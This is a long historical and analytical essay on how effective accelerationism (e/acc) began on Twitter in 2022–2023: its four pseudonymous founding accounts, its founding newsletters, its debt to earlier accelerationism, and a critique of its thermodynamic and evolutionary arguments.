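# The founding and early growth of effective accelerationism on Twitter, 2022–2023

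## What effective accelerationism is and how its beginnings can be known

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose supporters want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. The people behind four pseudonymous Twitter accounts are credited with starting it at the end of May 2022: Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular (also called swarthy) and creatine_cycle. By December 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles, and *The New York Times* had published an article about the movement.

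Supporters hold that technological progress is the cure for poverty, war and climate change, and that going too slowly is the greater danger. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argued in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, their fullest early statement, that free markets find uses for a new technology better than regulators do, because nobody at the top can model a system as complicated as a civilisation. They also wanted intelligence to spread to the stars, whether or not it stayed in human bodies.

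Andreessen gave a plainer version in a live Twitter conversation with the founders, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) ("pmarca" is his account name). He told them that society needs more material progress, technology and economic growth, and that most accelerationists of the left or right only want to speed things up in order to break them. He asked whether his view counted as e/acc. "Nailed it," Jezos replied. So from early on, the e/acc label covered both people who accepted the physics and the post-human future and people who simply wanted economic growth.

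The movement's opponents are easier to name than its programme. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, the writer Nadia Asparouhova identified AI safety and effective altruism as two of them. Supporters call both groups, along with other cautious people, "decels", short for decelerationists.

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing harm, including catastrophe, from advanced AI. It is much older than today's chatbots. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to these risks in 2005, and the web forum LessWrong later became a gathering place for people who worried about them. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Some of them work on catastrophic risks from AI, so the two communities overlap, and e/acc's disagreement with EA is mostly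 about this work. The tenets post of July 2022 criticized only "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

For years these were niche concerns. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop work for at least six months on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Over a thousand people initially signed it. In May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety about the risk of extinction from AI. E/acc was about ten months old when the open letter came out. Asparouhova interpreted e/acc's appeal to a wider set of technologists as a reaction to their own industry's leaders worrying publicly about AI.

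Bayeslord wrote that the founders valued "reliability engineering" and were tired of hearing that e/acc opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They objected instead to letting fear guide policy, and to the central control they expected fearful people to ask for.

### The older "/acc" labels

The word "accelerationism" and the abbreviation both predate 2022. Accelerationism is a family of arguments for speeding up capitalism and technology to transform society. It is usually traced to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who suggested in 1972 that radicals might push the market's own tendencies further instead of retreating from them. In the 1990s Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, turned this suggestion into a celebration of runaway capitalism and machine intelligence. The theorist Benjamin Noys, a critic of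 these ideas, gave them the name around 2010. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defined the movement as one that embraces technology and abstract thinking in order to "punch through to a postcapitalist future".

The word *post*capitalist marks the main difference from e/acc, whose founders like capitalism and want more of it. Since the late 2010s, white supremacists have also used "accelerationism" for a strategy of provoking social collapse through violence, but e/acc is not a branch of white supremacist accelerationism.

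The practice of putting a letter before "/acc" began with a factional dispute. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing, anti-capitalist accelerationism. Land wrote in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that they wanted to distinguish it clearly from a pro-capitalist "Right-accelerationist" counterpart, and he thought the attempt had done more to revive the argument than to settle it. Bloggers and Twitter users shortened the names of the two camps to L/Acc and R/Acc.

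A third camp, unconditional accelerationism (U/Acc), criticised both left and right accelerationists for attaching political conditions to a process that, in its view, nobody steers. *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis*, a post on the blog syntheticzero, was already using the abbreviation on 28 March 2017. The camp answered the question "what is to be done?" with "anti-praxis", meaning doubt that organised political action can direct capitalism at all, but its members repeatedly had to explain that this did not mean doing nothing.

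More variants of accelerationism followed, also named by prefix. The *u acc primer*, a reading list that appears from its text to date from about 2018, lists G/Acc, Bl/Acc and Z/Acc in its "alphabet of accelerationisms". The Polish philosopher Oskar Wielgosz has remarked that the varieties are hard to tell apart mainly because they developed on blogs and Twitter.

The custom had largely faded by about 2020. That date is an estimate based on accounts by participants such as Matt Colquhoun, who blogs as Xenogothic, since nobody counted the labels while people were using them. In *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (September 2020), he placed the unconditional blogs in the years 2016 to 2018. In *Nowhere Fast* (January 2023), he wrote that the once lively online scene "has now dried up completely". E/acc had by then been active on the same platform for seven months, which may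 suggest that the two groups had little to do with each other.

The founders of e/acc therefore revived a disused format. They also adopted the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and a note to the tenets post acknowledges that Land had seen it that way too. Some who remembered the earlier round of accelerationism were unimpressed. When the announcement appeared, the political scientist Samo Burja wrote that accelerationism was "unfortunately now just a buzzword". The "e" stands for "effective", a word taken from effective altruism as a joke at its expense.

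### Accounts, newsletters and live audio

Twitter, which its owner Elon Musk renamed X in July 2023, lets people post under any name, and this helped determine what evidence remains of the movement's beginnings. Unlike an anonymous account, a pseudonymous one keeps an invented name, so it can gather followers, friends and a reputation while the person behind it stays hidden. "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, was such an account. The press first reported in December 2023 that it belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist.

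The founders used Substack for anything longer than a tweet. Substack is a service on which anyone can publish a newsletter and have it emailed to subscribers. They also talked in Twitter Spaces, which are live audio conversations that other users can join and listen to. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in an online catalogue of internet culture, credits Spaces with building the community and says its manifestos appeared on Substack.

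### Timeline, May 2022 to December 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2022 | Swarthy publishes a Substack newsletter defining effective accelerationism; founding accounts announce it on Twitter. |
| 10 July 2022 | Beff Jezos and bayeslord publish the tenets post. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 3 March 2023 | Date on the transcript of Andreessen's Twitter Space with Beff Jezos and bayeslord. |
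| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in AI development. |
| 28 July 2023 | *Business Insider* reports on the theory and the investors embracing it, days after Twitter becomes X. |
| 7 October 2023 | *The Information* publishes "It's a Cult", a report on the movement. |
| 16 October 2023 | Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days. |
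| 1 December 2023 | *Forbes* publishes the legal name behind the Beff Jezos account. |
| 10 December 2023 | *The New York Times* publishes "This A.I. Subculture's Motto: Go, Go, Go". |

Six of the eleven entries on the list fall in the last six months, and the only entry between July 2022 and March 2023 is an event in which e/acc had no part. This partly reflects real growth. *Effective obfuscation*, a Citation Needed newsletter essay critical of both movements, says the phrase began to enter the mainstream only with the upheaval at OpenAI. But the later months are also better documented because reporters publish dated, edited, searchable articles, a kind of record that a handful of people talking on Twitter in the middle of the night mostly didn't leave.

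### The evidence and its weaknesses

Tweets are the best evidence for dates because Twitter timestamps each one and nobody can backdate it. But an author can delete a tweet or close an account, leaving only what somebody happened to save. Know Your Meme cites Internet Archive copies of the earliest tweets and of swarthy's newsletter. Since a saved copy shows only that a text existed by a certain day, "the first tweet" always means the first one anybody has found. The Know Your Meme entry also contains copying errors, spelling zestular's account name two different ways and dropping a letter from bayeslord's.

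The beginnings of an online movement can become hard to verify, as happened with the older accelerationism. Colquhoun argues that it began with Alex Williams's blog rather than with Land, but Williams deleted the blog, so later readers have to rely on people who remember it for much of the evidence.

Newsletters survive better, and they record the founders' views at length and at the time. They are less useful for tracing where those views came from. Jezos and bayeslord introduced the tenets post as "quickly put together" notes that followed several public and private conversations, so most of the thinking had happened in conversation before 10 July 2022. That date is therefore only the latest possible one for the ideas. Substack authors can also revise posts after publishing them, so an archived copy is preferable where one exists.

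Only the founders can describe those conversations, but their memories deserve the most caution because they had a movement to promote. In the Space with Andreessen, two of them explained its origin differently. Bayeslord recalled that they had put "a joke label" on beliefs many people already held, and that they had not intended the vagueness that helped it spread. Later, Jezos said that it "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meaning an idea built to spread and to beat pessimism. Both accounts could be partly true, for different people or different weeks. Still, deliberate design is the more flattering story in front of a famous investor, and Asparouhova reports Jezos conceding elsewhere that the first announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a throwaway provocation. Zestular, whom Jezos credited with the name, was absent that night, and someone said he was "lost to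 the wind".

Even the record of that conversation is second-hand. It is a typed transcript with spelling mistakes and question marks where the typist could not identify a speaker, so it is good evidence of the gist of what people said but not of their exact wording. For the many Spaces that nobody transcribed or recorded, the only evidence is what people remember.

Each number describes a single moment, even if it looks more reliable than a memory. A follower count that a reporter noted in December 2023 does not show how large the audience was a year earlier. Know Your Meme credits a tweet of 19 June 2022 joking about an e/acc flag with "over 200 likes in 10 months". Somebody evidently read that total off the screen in the spring of 2023, and we cannot tell how many of the likes came in the first week. Profile tags are even less reliable as evidence, since a user can add or remove "e/acc"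 in seconds and the old version of the profile disappears.

Reporters are outsiders who can ask awkward questions and check names, but the earliest press report in the timeline appeared fourteen months after the founding. Press reports also draw on one another, so five articles making the same claim may amount to one source. For example, Know Your Meme credits the founding newsletter to swarthy alone, while the main online encyclopedia entry on e/acc credits all four founding accounts, citing the *Business Insider* article of July 2023. Both entries use the phrase "earliest known reference", which suggests that one description drew on another at some point and that a detail changed in the process. The encyclopedia entry, which cites work from as late as October 2025, still calls the movement's precise origins unclear.

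## The first tweets of May and June 2022

The oldest known use of "e/acc" is in a reply to a joke. At the end of May 2022, creatine_cycle tweeted "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys, nbd" (no big deal), and tagged zestular, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Zestular replied "e/acc. effective accelerationism". Know Your Meme has a screenshot of the exchange, in which zestular's reply is timestamped 12:12 AM on 31 May 2022.

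The date is slightly uncertain because Twitter normally shows times in the reader's own time zone, and the screenshot doesn't identify the zone. If the time shown is Pacific, zestular replied just after midnight in San Francisco. If it is Universal Time, zestular replied at 5:12 p.m. San Francisco time, when it was still 30 May there.

The gap between the joke and the name is more informative. The screenshot shows "2m" beside creatine_cycle's tweet, Twitter's notation for a tweet two minutes old. If so, someone (or some archiving program) saved the page almost at once, and zestular supplied both the abbreviation and the full phrase within two minutes of the joke. The group had probably already settled on the name in the conversation that creatine_cycle was joking about, in which case the tweet shows only when the name became public, though a quick-witted person could have coined it that fast.

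Jezos confirmed that there had been a conversation when he replied to a user called BlochChinas on 31 May. He wrote that "at least in our conversation, we focused on post-humanist angles", and added that effective accelerationism aimed to widen the process of adaptation that had produced life and intelligence.

The ideas also circulated before the label. On 30 May bayeslord tweeted about being "a bit apprehensive" but thought that "the train isn't slowing down". bayeslord argued that nobody could redesign the economy to avoid what was coming, or "melt the GPUs", the chips that run AI models. The word "accelerationism" does not appear in the tweet, which fits bayeslord's later account. In the March 2023 Twitter Space, which diyhpl.us transcribed, bayeslord told Andreessen that over "a month or two" the friends had set out beliefs that had no label yet.

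Bayeslord also remembered talking with Jezos "back last January" about a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how fragile civilisation might be. This was probably January 2022 rather than 2023, because Bayeslord connected the worry with the growing political influence of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange collapsed in November 2022. If Bayeslord remembered correctly, the two were discussing these ideas about five months before the name appeared.

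Know Your Meme gives 31 May as the date of the term's earliest known use, as does a later copy of its entry. A web search finds nothing older, but this is weak evidence because search engines index only a fraction of old tweets. An earlier use wouldn't be surprising, since bloggers had been putting letters in front of "/acc" for years and effective altruism was famous enough that someone else could easily have made the same pun. An earlier tweet by someone else would change who coined the phrase, but it would matter much less to the history of the movement unless one of the four had seen it.

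### The announcement

"Introducing effective accelerationism," Jezos tweeted, calling e/acc a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". "Schizosphere" is slang for the part of Twitter where people free-associate and post half-formed theories. He ended by saying he hoped readers would "join us in this new endeavour".

The New Atlantis dates this tweet only to May 2022. Jezos most likely posted it on 30 or 31 May, since an introduction would normally come after the naming, which left only a day or so in the month. It is not known whether he posted it before or after his exchange with BlochChinas.

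Zestular, writing as swarthy, published the first newsletter on 31 May. The text includes bayeslord's tweet of 30 May and Jezos's reply to BlochChinas, so Zestular must have finished it after that reply, unless the tweets were added later. Any additions must have been made by 2 June, when the Internet Archive saved a copy.

In a tweet timestamped 3:20 AM on 1 June, Jezos wrote that effective accelerationism is what happens when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI. He ended the tweet with "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way." He posted it about 27 hours after zestular's reply, according to the timestamps, but the screenshots may come from viewers in different time zones.

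His later explanations of why e/acc began have a different emphasis. In the Space with Andreessen he again described a revolt by engineers, but this time they were talented people at big technology companies, "crushed by top-down bureaucracy", and he advised them to quit and start a company. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from 29 December 2023, four weeks after *Forbes* named him, he hardly mentioned engineers in his explanation and talked about pessimism instead. He said that gloom about technology was spreading online around "late 2021, early 2022", and that he felt some responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism".

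All three motives are compatible, and one short tweet can't show that he lacked the other two in 2022. But the tweet of 1 June is better evidence than the interviews of what was on his mind, because he wrote it that week. It is about who gets to control AI and doesn't mention despair about the future, which later became central to the story.

The humour poses a similar problem. The tweets use casual phrases such as "nbd", "schizosphere" and "unleash the beast", and their tone supports Jezos's admission that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The admission appeared in an essay that The New Atlantis had published by 13 February 2024. On Fridman's podcast, however, he said that irony had "purposefully camouflaged" the movement in its early days, since it is hard for a serious person to argue with a cartoon frog.

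The humour may well have worked as camouflage, but it is doubtful that anybody planned it that way, and there is no sign of such a plan in the surviving tweets from those first days. Some of the early writing was also presented without jokes. Swarthy's newsletter set out its case in numbered points on the day the name appeared, so a reader in the first week could have come across either the joke or the theory first.

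### The four accounts

Very little is known about creatine_cycle. At the time of the joke, the account's display name included "SF 05/18 - 06/04", apparently the dates of a stay in San Francisco. "With the boys" could equally describe friends together in a room there or in a late-night Twitter Space, and Spaces are what the founders remember. The joke is creatine_cycle's only tweet among the early ones that Know Your Meme collected.

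Zestular has the best claim to having coined the name. Jezos supported this from memory in March 2023, saying "I think Zesty who named it", though he may only have been remembering the tweet. Nine months after publishing the name and the first newsletter, zestular was absent from Twitter, and Bayeslord explained that zestular was "in an off-cycle for twitter right now".

Bayeslord's name refers to Bayesian statistics, a method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The account's owner had been making the argument before it had a label, and became one of e/acc's two regular public voices. Verdon told Fridman that bayeslord was still anonymous, "luckily and hopefully forever". When Fridman asked whether Verdon was also bayeslord, Verdon said no.

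The Jezos account used the handle @BasedBeff in the first tweets and @BasedBeffJezos later. Its owner, a physicist then known publicly only for his scientific work, told Fridman that he had opened an anonymous account to try out ideas. He said that being accountable for all his statements had narrowed what he allowed himself to think, and that he wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or achievements. He also described meeting bayeslord and "a few other guys" in Twitter Spaces, where they talked about the meaning of life. There is no sign that he set up the account to start a movement.

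### The first reactions

BlochChinas is the first person outside the group shown discussing e/acc in the dated tweets. The original question or comment is missing, so we have only Jezos's reply. It had one retweet and three likes in the copy swarthy put in the newsletter. This is the only audience figure that plausibly comes from the first days, but it covers a single tweet, and replies usually attract less attention than other tweets.

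Swarthy was already correcting "misconceptions" on 31 May, including the idea that e/acc was the same as effective altruism or right-wing accelerationism. People may have made these comparisons within hours, or Swarthy may have expected them because the name resembles both.

Most of the best-known reactions are undated. Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, reports that several users asked "What the f*** is e/acc", and she quotes Burja's complaint that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Burja added, "I guess unavoidable for Twitter subcultures?" Both reactions read like first encounters with the name, which would fit early June 2022. But people kept encountering it for the first time throughout 2023, and Asparouhova, writing after that, could have drawn on reactions from any of this period.

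A third reaction in the same passage probably came later. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the technology industry, called the movement's supporters "absolutely bonkers" and found their "fanaticism + god complex" exhausting. By one recollection, Gebru was sharing a link to the tenets post in February 2023, so the remark may date from about then. Her exhaustion also suggests that she had already known about the movement for some time.

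The earliest dated response of any size is a joke about a flag, which a user called Andr3jH posted on 19 June at 5:01 PM, according to a screenshot whose time zone is unknown. Andr3jH proposed a red e/acc flag with one big star and four small ones. Red stood for unstoppable progress, and the big star for the singularity, the point at which technological change outruns human control. The small stars stood for technology, the market, alignment and "poasting", a joke spelling of posting. The Chinese flag also has one large star and four small ones on red, which was presumably part of the joke.

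The flag shows that within three weeks someone other than the four accounts knew the ideas well enough to parody them and expected other people to understand the parody. Andr3jH's parody was evidently friendly, or at least not hostile. Alignment got its own star, which is curious given how often e/acc's critics later accused it of ignoring safety.

There are fewer dated examples after that. On 28 July 2022 the user utsu__kun adapted the Sermon on the Mount: "Blessed are the e/acc / For they will inherit the earth". The first plainly hostile tweet in Know Your Meme's selection is from 17 October, when growing_daniel described meeting an e/acc supporter at a meetup who explained that the point was to let the robots win, kill us and explore the galaxy without us.

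An encyclopedia of memes includes tweets that are funny or popular, so it surely left out some earlier critics. The selection shows only that a few people were joking about e/acc by mid-June 2022, and that by October one of its supporters was explaining it to strangers in person.

### One founder, two or four

Later accounts differ on how many founders there were, and the two online encyclopedias differ on whether zestular or all four accounts wrote the first newsletter. Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), a podcast episode from 11 March, introduced bayeslord and Jezos as the movement's "anonymous founders". Fridman called Jezos its "creator". In another podcast episode, *Accelerate or Die!*, the investor Joe Lonsdale presented Verdon as the man who "started e/acc", although the same description also calls him "one of its pioneers". In February 2024,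 Upstream's *Bayeslord and Nadia Asparouhova on Effective Accelerationism* (2024) called bayeslord "e/acc founder".

Each of these podcasts calls its guest or guests founders. Podcast descriptions are meant to interest people in an interview, so there is little reason for them to list two absent people whom hardly anyone has heard of. Zestular had drifted away from Twitter by March 2023, and creatine_cycle does not feature in any of these episodes, so the list of founders shrank to the two people who were still giving interviews. After *Forbes* published Verdon's name, he was also the only founder whom a host could introduce with a career and a company.

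Verdon sometimes claimed less credit than his hosts gave him. When Fridman credited him with the movement, he spoke of "my co-founder of e/acc, an account named @bayeslord". Later in the interview he said that "technically, e/acc was started in a basement", meaning the one at his parents' house, where he had moved after leaving his job. This was partly banter, since Fridman had just brought up the idea of someone starting a revolution from a basement with an army of bots. But it still makes the founding sound like one man's work, which is hard to reconcile with a joke that tagged three other people.

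The evidence suggests that zestular wrote the newsletter alone. It appeared under the title "swarthy's sensibles", and when Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* less than six weeks later, they sent readers to "the original post by Swarthy". They are unlikely to have described it that way if they had helped write it, since they had no obvious reason to give away credit and everyone involved still remembered who had done what.

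The four-author version may have grown out of a simple confusion. The newsletter quotes tweets by bayeslord and Jezos, and the joke that came just before it names all four accounts, so a hurried reader could easily take the group for the authors. (Zestular may of course have had help with the draft, which a byline wouldn't show.)

The dated tweets support crediting the movement to a group of four. Creatine_cycle publicly claimed the invention for all of them at the time, tagging the other three, and zestular's reply is the first known appearance of the name. Mother Jones traced e/acc to "a few anonymous Twitter accounts" in 2022, which is vaguer but closer to the evidence than the podcasts that named one man. In December 2023, *Business Insider* still reported that the "exact origins remain unclear", in a passage quoted by *Effective X*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. That is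 too pessimistic about the movement's public beginning, which can be dated to within a day or so, but fair about its private one, because nobody recorded the conversation. We don't know who first said the words aloud, or whether the other three contributed equally.

Jezos and bayeslord have a stronger claim than the others to being founders in a looser sense. Jezos made the announcement, the two of them wrote the tenets post, and they were the ones still explaining e/acc to investors and podcast hosts the following spring. Without that work, the name might have faded as Z/Acc did. But this claim depends on who built up the movement over the next year, which the tweets of May and June 2022 can't show.

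## What the founding newsletters said

Swarthy's newsletter of 31 May 2022 is a list of ten numbered points with tweets pasted between them. Know Your Meme reproduces eight of the points. Near the top, Swarthy quotes a sentence from Nick Land's introduction to accelerationism that describes it as "simply the self-awareness of capitalism". The first point sets a goal for humanity, to "preserve the light of consciousness". Swarthy illustrates it with a June 2018 tweet in which Elon Musk used the same phrase to argue for settling other planets.

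Swarthy also wrote that technology and market forces, together called "technocapital", are growing more powerful and that nobody can stop them. In Swarthy's view, advancing technology makes it easier to wipe out all conscious life in our part of the universe, but trying to stall progress has risks too. Swarthy argued that whoever first introduces advanced AI and controls its "hyper-parameters" (in machine learning, settings that engineers choose before training begins) will have enormous influence over the future of consciousness. The ninth point, in capitals, is "HUMANS HAVE AGENCY RIGHT NOW." The tenth defines e/acc as ideas and practices meant to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", so that new kinds of consciousness can flourish.

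Swarthy apparently believed that nobody can choose whether the change comes, but that the people who get there first can partly choose what form it takes. This leaves people something to do even if the force is unstoppable, which departs from the "anti-praxis" of the unconditional accelerationists.

The points also explain why swarthy had to deny that e/acc was the same as effective altruism or right-wing accelerationism. Land, the best-known thinker of the accelerationist right, appeared near the top of the page. An effective altruist could have written several of the points, including those about protecting consciousness and technology making extinction easier. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes the two movements' visions of the future as "more or less identical". In swarthy's list, they disagree mostly about whether slowing down would make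 anyone safer.

Swarthy's wording was still in use in December 2023, when Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quoted an e/acc "manifesto" that includes the definition from swarthy's tenth point almost word for word. She also quoted the claims that "going back is not an option" and that the universe is "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands". Neither is among the eight points Know Your Meme reproduces. They could be from swarthy's fourth and fifth points, or somebody may have revised the text later.

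Most of bayeslord's writing from the same weeks is now hard to find. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord published on 10 July, directed readers to "recent posts by Bayeslord". Reletter's directory page for bayeslord's Substack, *bayeslore*, gives a total of five issues but lists only four. None of the four looks like a founding text, and one is about meditation. The "recent posts" may have been published on another site, or they may have been tweets.

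The tweet of 30 May that swarthy pasted into the newsletter is therefore the best evidence of what bayeslord thought at the time. It ends with the line "Every problem must be solved online", probably in the engineering sense of "while the system is running". Bayeslord was apprehensive, but thought people would have to deal with the dangers without stopping technological development.

### From heat to capitalism

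The tenets post begins with physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight or food. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out into forms that can't do work. Left alone, a system drifts towards equilibrium, where nothing more happens. A living body stays away from equilibrium by taking in free energy and giving off heat.

Jezos and bayeslord took their central idea, "dissipative adaptation", from the physicist Jeremy England. England argued that matter continually driven by an outside energy source tends, under some conditions, to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and disperse more of that energy. The tenets post extends this idea to the whole universe, claiming that it "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy. Verdon later explained the idea more simply on the Lex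 Fridman Podcast, saying that people produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass and that life is "a sort of fire" that looks for fuel and grows.

Guillaume Verdon told Lex Fridman that he had spent about eight years on quantum computing and quantum machine learning before deciding that thermodynamics was the theory that mattered most at the scale of living things. He wrote the manifesto with bayeslord around the time he founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware based on thermodynamics.

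The rest of the argument extends the principle upwards, one level at a time:

- Things that copy themselves use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of dissipative adaptation.
- Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale. It lets an organism spot useful patterns within its lifetime instead of waiting for natural selection.
- Consciousness appears once intelligence becomes large and layered enough, much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature.
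- Companies, states and other groups are "meta-organisms" made of many minds. They compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources tend to go to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole.
- Capitalism is therefore itself a form of intelligence, since it keeps reshaping civilisation to capture more energy and usefulness.

Some steps are better supported than others. Evolution depends on replication, and replication uses energy. The claim about consciousness is a guess, as the word "posited" indicates. The step to companies is an analogy that depends on markets rewarding what is useful to everybody. They often do, but a company can also grow by polluting a river and leaving other people to pay for the damage.

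### Variance against control

The political part of the post rests on a theorem from biology, Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the post's version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, meaning how widely its members differ. Suppose that half of an economy's firms, by size, grow at 1 per cent a year and the other half at 5 per cent. Average growth starts at 3 per cent and then rises slowly, by about 0.04 of a percentage point in the first year, as the faster firms come to make up more of the economy. If every firm grew at 3 per cent, the average would stay at 3 per cent.

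Jezos and bayeslord concluded that a society must protect variance to stay adaptable. They thought central control was bad at this for several reasons. Officials work with crude models that capture only the first one or two rounds of consequences. Society is chaotic, and the people at the top see only part of it. Even a state that watched everyone would fail, because its officials would still have to reason with models simple enough for humans to understand. Corruption at the top spreads to everything below, and information gets worse as it travels up. Controllers are also tempted to make society more uniform because that makes it easier to control.

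Much of this resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, restated in the language of control engineering. This part of the post relies less on thermodynamics than any other, and none of it depends on dissipative adaptation.

The authors briefly recommended leaving new technologies to the free market. They warned against over-regulation without saying how much regulation would be too much, and they named no law or agency they wanted to abolish. They did not reject hierarchy altogether, because they thought hierarchies were part of civilisation's intelligence as long as they kept adapting. In a footnote, they were excited by the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's proposal for "network states", online communities that would acquire territory and govern themselves. Network states with different rules could compete for members and capital until several workable models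 emerged.

Verdon still put variance at the centre of e/acc in December 2023. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the movement was a response to the suppression of variance "in every aspect of life", and he wanted competition between cultures, governments and currencies as well as companies.

Fisher's theorem doesn't fully support this argument. "Fitness" in the theorem means success at reproducing, or in the economic version at growing, whether or not the growth is good for anyone. High variance also means many failures. A species usually survives them because one organism's failure rarely kills the rest. People who fear extinction from AI are worried about a single experiment that kills everyone, in which case variety among the other experiments would not help. The tenets post's only answer to that worry is its confidence that adaptation turns out well.

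### How far the physics reaches

That confidence needs explaining, because the argument against regulators is that civilisation is too complicated for anyone to model. If that is true, it is unclear how two people on Twitter could know where civilisation is heading.

Thermodynamics may offer a way out, since some of its laws hold whatever the details. You don't need to understand a single cell to know that energy that goes into a human body must be stored there or come out again. The LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* found no mistake in England's derivation, but concluded that dissipative adaptation isn't that kind of law.

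England started from a relation published by the physicist Gavin Crooks in 1999. The tenets post cites it as the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three related results. According to Crooks's relation, a process is more likely than its reverse by a factor of e^S, where S is the entropy produced, in suitable units. For example, when billiard balls roll to a stop, friction turns their motion into heat in the cloth. For the shot to run backwards, the atoms of the cloth would have to move in exactly the right way to turn all of that heat back into the balls' motion, which is extremely unlikely.

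England used the relation to compare two possible outcomes for the same system. As the LessWrong contributor explained, four things determine which is more likely:

1. how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium;
2. how easily the system could slip back from each outcome to where it started;
3. how much energy is dispersed, on average, on the way there;
4. how consistent that dispersal is across the different possible routes.

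The e/acc argument uses only the third term, dispersal. More dispersal makes an outcome more likely if everything else is equal, which is rarely true in real systems. You would need to know a planet's chemistry in detail to work out the other terms, so the general principle would save you very little work.

The principle also applies only to systems continuously driven by an outside source of energy. The Earth is such a system because the Sun supplies it with energy, but as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no outside source.

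Even on Earth, the link between life and energy dispersal is weak. Sunlight turns into heat whether it lands on bare soil or on a tree, so the tree makes little difference to the total. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, and it receives roughly the same total solar energy without any life. If the point were to produce entropy, black holes would do it far better than life, since the contributor estimates that throwing nutrients into a typical black hole creates more entropy than feeding them to bacteria could.

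This is a serious problem for any claim about what the universe as a whole favours. It doesn't affect the modest idea, which needed no new theorem, that living things that use energy well tend to spread.

### Intelligence without bodies

The tenets post is most radical about the human body. It says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". By contrast, it describes transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, as too attached to the human form. It predicts that people will one day look back on that attachment as we now look back on the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

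Jezos and bayeslord also argued on practical grounds that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" would have to move into something other than flesh to spread to the stars, because most of the universe's free energy is far from the solar system and biological bodies are poorly suited to space travel. The phrase comes from Musk's tweet and swarthy's first point, with "intelligence" added. Musk had wanted to extend life to other planets, but Jezos and bayeslord thought consciousness and intelligence could leave biological life behind.

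The slash matters because intelligence may exist without consciousness. Critics of this kind of future worry about "zombies", systems that are intelligent but have no inner experience. If zombies replaced humanity, consciousness would be lost, however intelligent they were. The tenets post dismisses the worry in one sentence, saying without explanation that zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious minds. One could just as easily guess the opposite, since if experience uses energy and adds nothing to performance, competition would tend to remove it. For anyone who shares swarthy's goal of preserving consciousness, this may be the most important gap in the post.

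### What the universe favours and what people should do

The first ten notes in the tenets post mainly describe how life, minds and markets work. The eleventh introduces a goal, which is not only to acknowledge the adaptive principle "but also help its acceleration". Further down, the post says e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" (quotation marks in the original) by "leaning into" the thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations.

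Philosophers have a standard objection to arguments like this, dating back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Facts about what *is* don't tell you what *ought* to be unless you add a premise about what is good. The LessWrong contributor raised this objection to e/acc in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. For most of history a great many infants died of natural causes, and nobody thinks we should have accepted those deaths because they were natural. A reader commenting on the tenets post made the same point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil.

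The cancer example is a little unfair. A supporter can reply that nothing in the post requires people to accept whatever happens. Its goal is the growth of life and intelligence, and a disease that kills people works against that. But this reply adds the missing premise that more life and intelligence would be good. That may well be true, but physics can't establish it.

The newsletters' vocabulary makes the gap harder to notice. In the second note, matter captures free energy and converts it into *entropy*, but in the later discussion of the "will of the universe", civilisations convert free energy into *utility*. Entropy is a physical quantity, whereas "utility" ordinarily means usefulness or benefit to somebody. The word already appears in the first note, where matter extracts "energy and utility" from its surroundings, so the argument includes something that sounds valuable from the start.

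Another difficulty is that if the universe really pushed us irresistibly towards growth, nobody would need a movement to help. The LessWrong contributor compared this to falling out of an aeroplane, when you can't choose whether to obey gravity.

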